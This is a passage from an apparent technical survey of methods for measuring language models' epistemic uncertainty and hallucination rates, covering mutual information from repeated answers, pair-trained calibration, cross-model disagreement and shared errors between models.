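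Grouping mistakes don't invalidate the bound either. If a faulty rule puts "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" in one group, the score drops to 0, which is a valid but useless bound. If the rule treats two wordings of one answer as different, the score again includes some dependence between styles.

The proof requires a fixed rule that assigns each answer to a group without looking at the other answers, but existing methods generally compare the sampled answers with one another. Sharma and David compare two programs by *symbolic execution*, which traces what a program does to placeholder inputs, and treat them as equivalent if the test finds no difference within ten seconds. They then link chains of matches, so two programs that don't match each other still share a group if both match a third. Whether two programs share a group can therefore depend on what else is in the sample. Fixing the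 groups on one set of answers and computing the score on another would restore the guarantee, provided the rule could also place new answers.

### When an informed source would depend on the earlier answer

When a prompt contains an earlier answer, any source responding to it also has access to that answer, so the two answers may not be independent. The bound holds only if an informed source would ignore the earlier answer.

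The wording of the prompt can break this condition. If it asks for *another* UK city, a perfectly informed source will avoid the one already named. With k equally good answers and no repeats, the mutual information between the first two answers is ln[k/(k − 1)], which is 0.020 for fifty cities, 0.105 for ten answers and 0.693 for two. A perfectly informed source asked for another Civil War faction would therefore get the highest score possible with two answers, the same as the fourth model in the table. The supposed lower bound would be 0.693 even though the true distance is 0, because the correct reference distribution for that prompt isn't a product distribution.

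Leaving out the word "another" may not be enough. In conversation, repeating a question that has just been answered usually suggests that the first answer was unsatisfactory, and a model trained on human text could respond as if its first answer was.

When a question is ambiguous, answers can depend on each other even if the answerer isn't missing any knowledge. One example that Staliūnaitė and colleagues take from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, is "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" The accepted answers are mafic rocks, which dominate the oceanic crust, and granite, the most common rock in the continental crust. If "granite" is already in the prompt, a geologist could reasonably conclude that the question is about continents and also answer "granite". The independence premise fits questions like "Name a city in the UK" much better, because an earlier answer doesn't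 help clarify what they mean.

According to Tomov and colleagues, the method assumes that a model that knows the answer is harder to mislead with a wrong answer in the prompt. They argue that this doesn't seem to hold in practice, and they cite research on *knowledge conflicts*, cases where a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training.

Copying of this kind doesn't invalidate the bound, since an informed source would ignore the wrong answer and the model doesn't. But it makes the score a worse measure of ignorance. For example, two models might both answer "insulin" 95% of the time and "cortisol" 5% of the time when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. If one ignores earlier answers and the other repeats whatever answer is in the prompt, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.199, although they are equally truthful when a user simply asks the question. If models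 differ more in how readily they copy than in their knowledge, the score will mostly rank them by how readily they copy.

### How well the score finds errors

Mutual information equals the entropy of the second answer minus the entropy that remains once the first answer is known:

I(Q) = H(Q2) − H(Q2 given the first answer)

The subtraction should help when the remaining variety consists of good answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without it with the question of how many levels there are in Pac-Man. Two answers are accepted, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor that relied on semantic entropy gave a 73.8% chance of error.

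But when a question has one right answer, all the variety in the model's answers is error, and the subtraction discards useful evidence. A model that splits evenly between insulin and cortisol, whatever the prompt already contains, has an entropy of 0.693 and a mutual information of 0. Mutual information should therefore do better than entropy on questions with several right answers and worse on questions with one.

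*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original results roughly as follows: the gains over measures of agreement were mainly on questions with several answers, and the benefit was limited on standard questions with one answer.

The results for computer programs fit the same pattern. Sharma and David grouped programs by what they do, so a clearly specified problem has only one right group. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct easy problems and measured the correlation between each uncertainty score and the share of test cases that the model's top program passed. A useful score should have a strongly negative correlation. The correlation was −0.56 for semantic entropy and −0.22 for mutual information. Sharma and David suspect that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous,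 but they didn't test ambiguous ones.

Tomov and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in a test of how well scores rank questions by true distance, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA's single-answer questions, the score from earlier answers reached 0.69–0.90 across six models. It equalled semantic entropy for one model and fell slightly below it for the other five. On their first set of questions with several answers, built from the MAQA dataset, it reached 0.53–0.60 and matched or beat semantic entropy for every model. The largest gain was from 0.55 to 0.60, for Gemma 3 12B.

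The differences are in the expected direction but very small, and a score of 0.60 is close to guessing. On the second set, built from AmbigQA, there was no gain, with scores of 0.56–0.66 compared with 0.57–0.67 for semantic entropy.

The contrast between the two datasets may arise because most AmbigQA questions call for one answer and have several accepted answers only because their wording allows several readings. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the first dataset, gives this explanation for its finding that questions with several answers lowered the AUROC of existing scores significantly more on its own dataset than on AmbigQA. AmbigQA is therefore a weak test of a method designed for questions with several answers, and it is also where the independence premise is most doubtful.

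These results don't contradict the bound, because mutual information is a lower bound on D(Q‖P1×P2) for pairs of answers, and Tomov and colleagues measured D(P‖Q) for a single answer to the plain question. Their experiment tests whether the score can serve as a proxy for the distance on the plain question, and it mostly can't when questions have several answers.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found much worse results when they used the score to predict errors. They measured performance with the *prediction rejection ratio*, which compares how fast accuracy rises as one discards the answers with the highest predicted chance of error. Discarding at random gives 0, and discarding all the wrong answers first gives 1. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

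| Questions | Mutual information from earlier answers | Semantic entropy | Probability of the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.014 | 0.421 | 0.483 |
| TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.641 | 0.738 |
| Yes/no questions, many with conflicting evidence | −0.160 | 0.086 | 0.444 |

The last row deserves little weight because its test set had only 100 questions, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", and either answer counted as right when the evidence conflicted. The figures in all three rows measure the raw scores only indirectly, since they come from a small neural network that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained to predict errors from each score.

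Even so, 0.014 on AmbigQA is hard to reconcile with the near tie that Tomov and colleagues found on questions from the same source. One test predicted wrong answers, while the other ranked distances. The tests may also have presented the earlier answers differently, which would affect this score far more than it would affect semantic entropy.

Leftover ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the true ambiguity labels to send ambiguous and unambiguous questions to separate error predictors, the result for mutual information rose only to 0.058 on AmbigQA and fell to 0.196 on TriviaQA. If ambiguity had been hiding a strong signal of error in the score, the labels should have helped to reveal it.

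All of these tests used GPT-3.5 or open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, which are old or small by 2026 standards. A stronger model might copy from its prompt less often, which would reduce the noise, but it might also repeat its errors more consistently and so score 0 on more of them.

Another reason to expect weak results from any model is that the earlier answer in the prompt came from the model itself, so it contains no new information about diabetes or the Civil War. In the coin example, the flip came from the unknown coin, so the predictor should change its forecast after a head. A model that treated the earlier answer as its own guess would have no reason to change its second answer, and it would score 0 however little information it had about the question. The score needs the model to treat the earlier answer as an informed person's, and to change its second answer only when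 the earlier one would add to the information it already has. Ordinary training does not ensure this, but training on pairs of answers from the source would reward it.

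## What is gained by training on pairs of answers?

Johnson and colleagues make the earlier answer informative by changing the training data. For each question, they collect two independent answers from the source that the model should imitate, such as two human experts. They train the model to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. During training the first answer comes from an informed source, so using it improves the model's prediction of the second whenever it adds information.

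They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer during a test. Peeking helps only a student who hasn't learned the material, so the size of the improvement measures the gap in knowledge. They call the model's use of the first answer "cheating".

The training loss is ordinary log loss on the pair. If a model ignores the first answer when predicting the second, its average loss is higher by exactly the mutual information between the two answers. For the predictor that can't tell a coin with 90% heads from one with 10%, the increase is 0.222 nats per pair.

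After training, the model generates an answer y, which is put in the slot that held an expert's answer during training, so nobody has to supply a second answer. The model then computes the probability of y coming up again. This gives two probabilities, p(y) without y in the slot and p(y|y) with it. For the coins, they are 0.5 and 0.82.

### Why pairs reveal the hidden spread

Take all the questions that receive the same predictions from a model. If the model is calibrated, its probability p(y) is the average, over that group, of the reference probability P(y). Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if it also correctly reports how much P(y) varies within the group. (With more than two possible answers, it must report the covariances between answers too.)

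A model that makes calibrated predictions about pairs already contains this information. For any one question, two independent answers are both y with probability P(y)². A calibrated pair model therefore gives the pair (y, y) the average of P(y)² over the group, and the average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance:

p(y)p(y|y) − p(y)² = variance of P(y) within the group

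For the coins this is 0.5 × 0.82 − 0.25 = 0.16. Each coin's true probability of heads is 0.4 away from the prediction of 0.5, and 0.4² = 0.16. The same algebra with two different answers gives the covariances. The algebra can also be reversed, so every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. Any technique that improves ordinary calibration can therefore improve second-order calibration when applied to pairs.

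The second answer is essential because single flips look the same whether the coins are fair or oppositely biased, which is the ambiguity behind Barber's theorem. Two flips of the same coin match 50% of the time if the coins are fair and 82% of the time if they are biased. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test called *epistemic calibration* that needs only one label per input. A model passes if, among all inputs for which it predicts the same distribution of possible probabilities, the share of "yes" labels equals the mean of that distribution. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, the predicted spread carries no information about the label beyond the mean. The test therefore checks only the mean, not the spread. For example, a predictor that reports no spread for the biased coins would pass, because half of their flips are heads.

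Pair training also fixes a weakness of the mutual-information score, which gives no lower bound on the distance D(P‖Q) for the plain question when the model's second answer merely reacts to its first. In a calibrated pair model, the two answers are related only through which question in the group was asked, so by the data-processing inequality their mutual information is at most the average D(P‖Q) for a single answer. In the coin example, the mutual information is 0.222 and the average distance is 0.368.

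### The two scores and their guarantees

The first score from Johnson and colleagues is a variance:

V(y) = p(y)[p(y|y) − p(y)]

If the pair model is calibrated, V(y) is the average squared gap between p(y) and the reference probability P(y). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean, then gives a confidence interval for P(y). With probability at least 1 − β, P(y) is within √(V(y)/β) of p(y).

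The other score is a ratio, which they call the *confidence*:

C(y) = p(y)/p(y|y)

Training on pairs of answers limits the rate of statistical hallucinations, which are answers the reference would never give. They make up at most 1 minus the average confidence of the model's responses. To prove this, suppose the reference never gives y on a share h of the questions in a group. Then P(y) must average p(y)/(1 − h) on the rest, so the average of P(y)² over the whole group is at least p(y)²/(1 − h). For a calibrated model, this average equals p(y)p(y|y), so h ≤ 1 − p(y)/p(y|y) = 1 − C(y).

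Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.9 once A is in the first slot. The variance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the confidence is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, so at most 44% of such answers are ones the reference would never give.

Two cases fit these numbers, and pairs of answers aren't enough to distinguish them. In the first, the reference never gives A on 44% of the questions in the group and gives it 90% of the time on the others, so the limit is exact. In the second, the reference gives A about 95% of the time on half the questions and about 5% of the time on the other half, so there are no statistical hallucinations.

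The interval is much less useful than the limit here. At 95% confidence it extends √(0.20/0.05) = 2 in each direction, which covers every possible probability. If A's probability rose only from 0.5 to 0.502, the variance would be 0.001 and the interval would run from 0.36 to 0.64. The intervals are wide because Chebyshev's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

The table shows how the two scores behave for other values.

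| p(y) | p(y given y) | Variance | Confidence | Limit on answers the reference never gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.556 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 98% |

The fourth row could be "Leeds" as the name of a UK city, which is an unlikely but safe answer. In the last row, the variance is small only because the probability was already small, and the confidence shows that the answer is probably a guess. Confidence is the more useful score for open-ended questions, where every individual answer is unlikely.

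If a system answers only when 1 − C(y) is below 5%, at most 5% of the answers it gives are statistical hallucinations. This holds for any method of choosing answers that depends on the question only through the model's pair probabilities. The guarantee holds on average over questions that the model can't distinguish.

The limit can also be far too cautious. According to Johnson and colleagues, it is exact when P(y) takes just two values within the group, zero and one other. If the model is also unsure how the experts usually phrase their answers, P(y) varies for reasons unrelated to truth, and the confidence drops. Methods that group answers by meaning can ignore differences in phrasing.

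### What the experiments found

Johnson and colleagues tested the variance on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, using annotators' votes among ten classes as the reference. They trained on two randomly chosen labels at a time and gave the competing methods the same labels as separate examples.

Their main measure is the second-order calibration error, the average difference between a model's estimate of its squared error and its actual squared error, summed over the ten classes. They also made the task harder by adding classes that made the labels more random and by scrambling the pixels in the middle of each image. SNGP in the table is a type of network designed to output higher uncertainty for images unlike its training data.

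| Method | Reported squared error | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error | Same error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| SNGP with its own variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The ensemble's actual squared error nearly tripled on the harder task, to 0.148, but its own estimate was still 0.014. Its members agreed on the same wrong answers. The SNGP trained on pairs had an estimated error of 0.153 and an actual error of 0.150. Pair training improved the model's estimate of its own error, but not its predictions. On the standard task, the pair-trained SNGP and the ensemble both had an accuracy of 94.9%.

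Their language experiment used a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 19 million parameters, trained from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were randomly chosen true statements about the digit, such as that it is six, that it is even, or that its name has three letters. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. The researchers then sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits and checked them all.

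For digit 236, which the model had learned, the answer "That's eight" had a probability of only about 6%, because there were many other ways to answer, but its confidence was about 1.0. For digit 2506, which the model hadn't learned, the confidence was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even, 0.28 for the statement that its name has five letters, and 0.094 for a spelled-out "seven". If all ten digits are equally likely, these statements are true with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The match isn't perfect, since two statements that the digit is six got 0.25 and 0.29 instead of 0.1.

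Across the whole test, the share of false statements at each level of confidence was generally a little below the theoretical limit. Filtering by confidence also kept more answers at a lower error rate than filtering by the answer's probability or by the size of its group of equivalent answers. But the test was close to an ideal case for the method, because a true statement about a digit had the same probability whichever digit it described, the condition under which the limit is exact.

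Some confidence values were above 1, which a calibrated model can't produce, because an average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average. Values slightly above 1 usually belonged to correct statements, but a few values were enormous. For digit 236, the model once gave a rare false answer, "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters". With this statement in the first slot, its probability of coming up again fell by a factor of about 15,000, so its confidence was about 15,000. A filter that accepted all high confidence values would have accepted it. Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting any answer whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction. This is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover an uncalibrated model.

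In a third experiment, an 85-million-parameter transformer learned from pairs of expert routes across a grid with a frozen lake. The experts always had the location of an unsafe patch of ice, and both routes in a pair avoided the same patch, but the model received the location only half the time. With ordinary imitation, the model would cross the ice at random when the location was hidden. In that case, the filter with a 5% threshold rejected the lake crossings and kept the routes around the lake.

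Training on pairs also affects how the reference is defined, as in the lake example. Any information the two answerers share counts as part of the question, even if the model never receives it, while independent differences between them count as aleatoric uncertainty. If experts share a mistaken belief, the reference therefore includes it.

### Guarantees for a miscalibrated model

For yes/no questions, Johnson and colleagues can avoid assuming calibration. They need a held-out set of questions with paired answers that the model didn't train on.

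Write each answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let p be the model's probability of yes. With a single answer, the squared error (answer − p)² mixes the model's error with the randomness of the answer. With two independent answers, one can multiply the two errors instead:

(first answer − p)(second answer − p)

For a given question, this product averages (P − p)², where P is the true probability of yes. The randomness in the two answers averages out because they are independent. If p = 0.5 and the coin is fair, the product is +0.25 when the flips match and −0.25 when they don't, so it averages 0. If each coin instead always lands on the same side, the flips always match and the average is 0.25, the square of the true error of 0.5.

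The procedure divides each product by the variance the model reported for that question, replacing any variance below a small minimum with that minimum. It then averages the results over the held-out set and computes an upper confidence limit for the average. It multiplies every reported variance by this limit before computing the Chebyshev interval. This correction factor approaches 1 for a second-order calibrated model with plenty of data and grows if the model understates its errors. The resulting intervals are valid for any predictor and any source. Barber proved that intervals with this guarantee cannot also be short when each question has only one answer.

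A precise interval requires a lot of data. Suppose the minimum variance is 0.0004 and the held-out average is 1. The narrowest 95% interval would ideally be ±0.09, but with a million held-out pairs and Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest way to compute the upper limit, it is ±0.24. A newer method based on betting gave considerably tighter limits in the paper's tests. The guarantee also holds only over randomly drawn questions, so it may fail on a subset chosen afterwards, such as the questions where the model's reported uncertainty is lowest.

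Asking whether the source's answer matches the model's turns an open-ended question into a yes/no question. But if fifty cities are equally good answers, the true probability of a match is only 0.02, and an interval of ±0.09 is too wide to distinguish that from zero.

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) use paired yes/no labels to measure and correct a model's second-order calibration error. They first add a little random noise to the model's outputs, because without some such simplification the estimate might never become accurate, however many pairs they collect. With n pairs, the error of their estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

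In one test, the variances predicted by a deliberately undertrained ensemble had almost no relation to the true ones (correlation 0.10). After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the second-order calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Another test used crowd workers' votes on the sentiment of 300 weather-related items, and the task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. The method found 46 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 31 for a correction of the mean alone and 50 for perfect information. The votes were real, but the researchers constructed the model scores so that neither the mean nor the variance was informative without the other.

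### More than two answers per question

Pairs determine the average and the variance of the reference probabilities but not the rest of their distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to k answers per question. The predictor outputs a mixture of distributions, such as "half of these coins have 90% heads and half have 10%". It is *higher-order calibrated* if this mixture matches the actual mixture among the questions that receive the same prediction.

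Under this stronger condition, the predictor's estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the average KL divergence D(P‖Q) over those questions. The estimate is still an average over a group, because the predictor gives the same estimate for questions it can't distinguish.

Pairs of answers are enough to measure spread with squared probabilities, but not with entropy. Two cases fit the worked example. In the first, the reference never gives A on 44% of the questions, and the average distance is 0.513 nats. In the second, for every question there is some chance that the reference gives A, and the average distance is 0.486 nats. A third answer per question would help to tell the cases apart, because all three answers would be A 40.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second.

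The guarantees improve slowly with k, the number of answers in each group. For yes/no questions, perfect calibration on groups of k answers ensures that the predicted mixture is within 1/√k of the true one, where the largest possible distance is 2. This bound is 0.71 for pairs and 0.1 for groups of a hundred. On CIFAR-10H, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, and continued to improve significantly beyond pairs.

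### What stands between pairs and large language models

Independent answers are easy to collect when several people can label the same item. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a large model can also supply as many answers as needed when it is used to train a smaller one, although the large model then becomes the reference. Some questions can't have a second answer, such as whether a particular patient recovered.

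Calibration is harder to achieve. For a short list of labels, one can build a network that always gives the pairs (A, B) and (B, A) the same probability, as calibration requires, and penalize it for predictions that imply a negative variance. Johnson and colleagues couldn't enforce either property for whole sentences. Instead, they joined the two answers into one text, padded to a constant length so that the second answer's position didn't make it harder to predict.

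More data is also needed when there are more possible answers. Ahdritz and colleagues describe a simple procedure that counts how often each combination of answers occurs within a group of questions. By their formula, bringing the error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 8,000 pairs per group with ten possible answers, and about 69 million with a thousand. If the number of possible answers is unlimited, the formula gives no finite number of pairs. Training a neural network on pairs may take far fewer, because the network can generalize across answers, but the result is then not guaranteed.

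A test also can't easily certify that a language model is calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reduced their models' loss by recalibrating them, so the calibration error was at least as large as that reduction. It could be larger, because a better correction might exist.

The confidence score can be dangerously misleading if pair training fails and nobody notices. A pair model that hasn't learned to use the first answer has p(y|y) = p(y), so every answer gets a confidence of exactly 1, including the model's worst guesses.

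Researchers have applied related methods to language models only in simpler settings. *JUCAL* (2026) calibrates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, using predictions from fine-tuned language models with 17 to 770 million parameters. It covers six text classification tasks, in which the models choose from a fixed list of labels instead of writing answers. Ahdritz and colleagues demonstrated their method on images, and Ciosek and colleagues used synthetic data and the weather votes. Johnson and colleagues suggested that a practical approach for large models would be to collect pairs for fine-tuning, the shorter training stage that adapts an existing model. None of these papers reports training on pairs with a large language model that writes free-form answers.

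## Can a stand-in replace the missing reference?

Collecting pairs of answers and retraining a model on them takes a lot of resources. A less demanding approach is to replace the reference P with a distribution R that anyone can sample, and measure how far the model's distribution Q is from R. Researchers have tried two kinds of stand-in, the answers of other models and an idealised version of the same model.

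Total variation distance shows what such a swap can guarantee. It obeys the triangle inequality, so Q's distance from P differs from Q's distance from R by at most the distance between R and P. If Q is 0.10 from R, and R is at most 0.05 from P, then Q is between 0.05 and 0.15 from P. But if nobody can limit the distance between R and P, the measured distance guarantees nothing about P. (KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a close stand-in guarantees even less there.)

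### Other models' answers as the reference

Hamidieh and colleagues compare a model's answers with those of other models, which can expose a false answer that the model repeats every time. Their method needs only the text of the answers, not the probabilities, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface.

The method uses a similarity measure that is near 1 for two answers with the same meaning and lower for answers with different meanings. Self-similarity is the average similarity between two answers from the model. Cross-similarity is the average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model. The epistemic term is the gap between them:

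epistemic term = self-similarity − cross-similarity

The aleatoric term is 1 − self-similarity. Adding the two terms cancels self-similarity, so the total is 1 − cross-similarity, which measures how much the model's answers differ on average from the other models' answers.

The table shows the scores for a simplified measure that is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise.

| Model's answers | Stand-in's answers | Self-similarity | Cross-similarity | Epistemic term | Total variation from stand-in |
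|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol 100% | Insulin 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Royalists 100% | Royalists 50%, Parliamentarians 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insulin 50%, cortisol 50% | Insulin 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insulin 60%, cortisol 40% | Insulin 100% | 0.52 | 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.4 |
| Cortisol 100% | Cortisol 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Hamidieh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the similarity measure, the absolute value of the epistemic term never exceeds the total variation distance between the model and the stand-in. If the stand-in equalled P, the absolute value would be a lower bound on the model's distance from P, but the bound can be weak. A model that guesses between insulin and cortisol gets 0 even when the stand-in is right, and a model that leans towards the right answer can get a negative score.

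The last row is more serious. If the other models also always answer "cortisol", the term is 0 and the model's answer is always false.

The derivation assumes a collection of models whose average response distribution equals the true one. Hamidieh and colleagues give three conditions for approximating this. The models should cover different plausible answers. They shouldn't be near-copies of one another, since cross-similarity would then be close to self-similarity whether or not the answers were true. Each model's weight should be proportional to its credibility, so equal weights suit only models that perform about equally well.

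To meet these conditions, they used five models of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters) from different companies: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. This is a sensible choice, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds. Five companies can train their models on the same false claim, and the models would still be varied, distinct and equally accurate.

### Where disagreement between models helps

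The experiments covered ten tasks, with 100 prompts from each. To compare the methods on equal terms, Hamidieh and colleagues gave each one ten sampled answers. The self-agreement score used ten answers from one model, while the total score used two answers from each of the five models. Another language model judged which answers were right.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models. It leaves out the translation task, for which the paper reports two incompatible sets of figures.

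| Task | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| HotpotQA (combining several documents) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| NQ-open (search-engine questions) | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
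| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The total beats the aleatoric term on every row, but the epistemic term alone often performs close to chance. The epistemic term helps most where a model is confidently wrong. Among the third of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had higher epistemic scores than right ones. This difference was also clear in the most self-consistent 5% of answers, and it faded as the aleatoric score rose. Some earlier methods use another model only when a model's own answers vary, so they skip the cases where another model is most useful.

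Taking more samples from one model doesn't have the same effect as adding other models. On TriviaQA, the aleatoric score reached 0.71–0.84 with twenty answers from one model, while the total score reached 0.84–0.93 with one answer from each of five models. Replacing the other companies' models with noisy copies of the model itself gave smaller gains, as expected from the condition on near-copies.

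The method works worse when a question has several good answers. Two models can disagree by naming different UK cities without either being wrong. Across tasks, the epistemic term's AUROC rose with the overlap between the questions that different models answered correctly (correlation 0.72). Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that the term is most informative when a question has one right answer, which the models phrase alike, and a variety of wrong ones. The term therefore complements the mutual-information score from earlier answers, which does relatively better on questions with several answers.

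A weak stand-in can also mislead. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models at 69%, and the next best was at 61%. For Llama, the epistemic term had an AUROC of 0.346, so it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding it to the aleatoric term lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. When a model is better than its peers, disagreement with them can be a sign that it is right. On TriviaQA, though, the total still beat the aleatoric term for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with smaller models as the stand-in.

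### Errors that the models share

The gain on TruthfulQA was the smallest in the table. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but the gain would also be small if the models had all learned the same misconception.

Other experiments show that models do share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

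Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough estimates of quantities and found an average correlation of 0.827 between two models' errors on the same items. Extreme quantities inflate that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64–0.67. Errors weren't distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, so using models from different companies may not help much.

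Some of this agreement may have causes other than missing knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) identifies two other sources of shared error patterns: using the same random seed for several models, and a model's preference for a particular answer letter. Letter preference could explain some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests, but not correlated errors in numerical estimates.

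Using better models as the stand-in may make shared errors more of a problem. In one test, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they would have chosen the same option a third of the time by chance. The actual rate was substantially higher, and it was highest between accurate models.

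A more elaborate formula can't remove shared errors. *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the average semantic entropy of several models to the average KL divergence of each model from their pooled distribution. With equal weights, this sum is the entropy of the pooled distribution. The paper proves that the score is zero exactly when every model always gives the same answer, and calls this the ideal state, but the proof doesn't require that answer to be true. On 200 TriviaQA questions with three models, the score had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.687 for average semantic entropy. However, after discarding the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy was 39.4% with either score.

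### Splitting the distance into visible and invisible parts

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the problem exact by splitting the models' average distance from the reference into a *visible* part, the models' disagreement, and an *invisible* part, the pooled prediction's distance from the reference.

The split is simplest with a *geometric pool*, which averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. For S models with distributions q₁ to q_S, the pool is

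G(y) = [q₁(y) × … × q_S(y)]^(1/S) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the average of ln q(y) over the models is ln G(y) + ln Z. Substituting this into the formula for the KL divergence gives

average D(P‖q) = −ln Z + D(P‖G)

The models' average distance from the reference P is the sum of −ln Z and D(P‖G), the distance from the reference to the pool. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1 and −ln Z is never negative. D(P‖G) is never negative either, so the average distance is at least −ln Z for any question and any reference. We can compute this lower bound without P, but we can't compute D(P‖G) without it.

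Here are three pairs of models. The reference splits evenly between the factions in the first row and is always "insulin" in the others.

| Two models' answers | Average distance | Visible part | Invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalists 90% and 10%, otherwise Parliamentarians | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Insulin 90% and 10%, otherwise cortisol | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| Insulin 5% and 5%, otherwise cortisol | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

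The visible part is the same in the first two rows, although the models in the first row never give a false answer. In the last row the models make the same large error, and none of it is visible.

The bound also applies only to the average. It shows that at least one model is at least −ln Z from the reference, but not which one.

### How much disagreement reveals

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the two parts in public models, which they tested on web text collected in August 2026, and in small character-level models they trained themselves. In most of the ensembles in the fits below, the models differ only in their random seed or in small changes to training, but the Qwen ensembles pair models from two generations. The distances are averages over next-token predictions in ordinary text, so the reference is the text itself, including any errors.

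Both parts shrink roughly as a power of the model's size. If N is the number of parameters, each part is proportional to N^(−exponent).

| Model family | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent | Fall in visible part, model ten times larger | Fall in invisible part, model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
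| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

(Another fit in the same paper, restricted to Pythia models that differ only in their seed, gives a visible exponent of 0.138.)

Both parts of the distance shrink as models get larger, but the invisible part, the pool's own error, shrinks faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share. This is consistent with the finding that accurate models share more of their errors, since larger models still disagree less. The multiple-choice test also covered only questions that both models got wrong, where a larger model may still share a higher proportion of its remaining errors.

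The visible share is still small, and its exact size depends on the unknown entropy of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that entropy at 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte. The largest Delphi models, with 9.7 billion parameters, have an average loss of 0.446, so subtracting the entropy leaves a distance of 0.113 to 0.186. After an adjustment for the small number of models, the visible part is 0.016, or 9% to 14% of that distance. For the smallest Delphi models, the range is 8% to 9%. If the entropy is at the low end of the estimates, the visible share has barely grown over a twentyfold increase in model size.

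Extrapolating to much larger models is risky. A power law fits the data equally well whether it describes the invisible part of the distance or the total distance. But if it described the total distance, the visible share would eventually exceed 100%, which is impossible.

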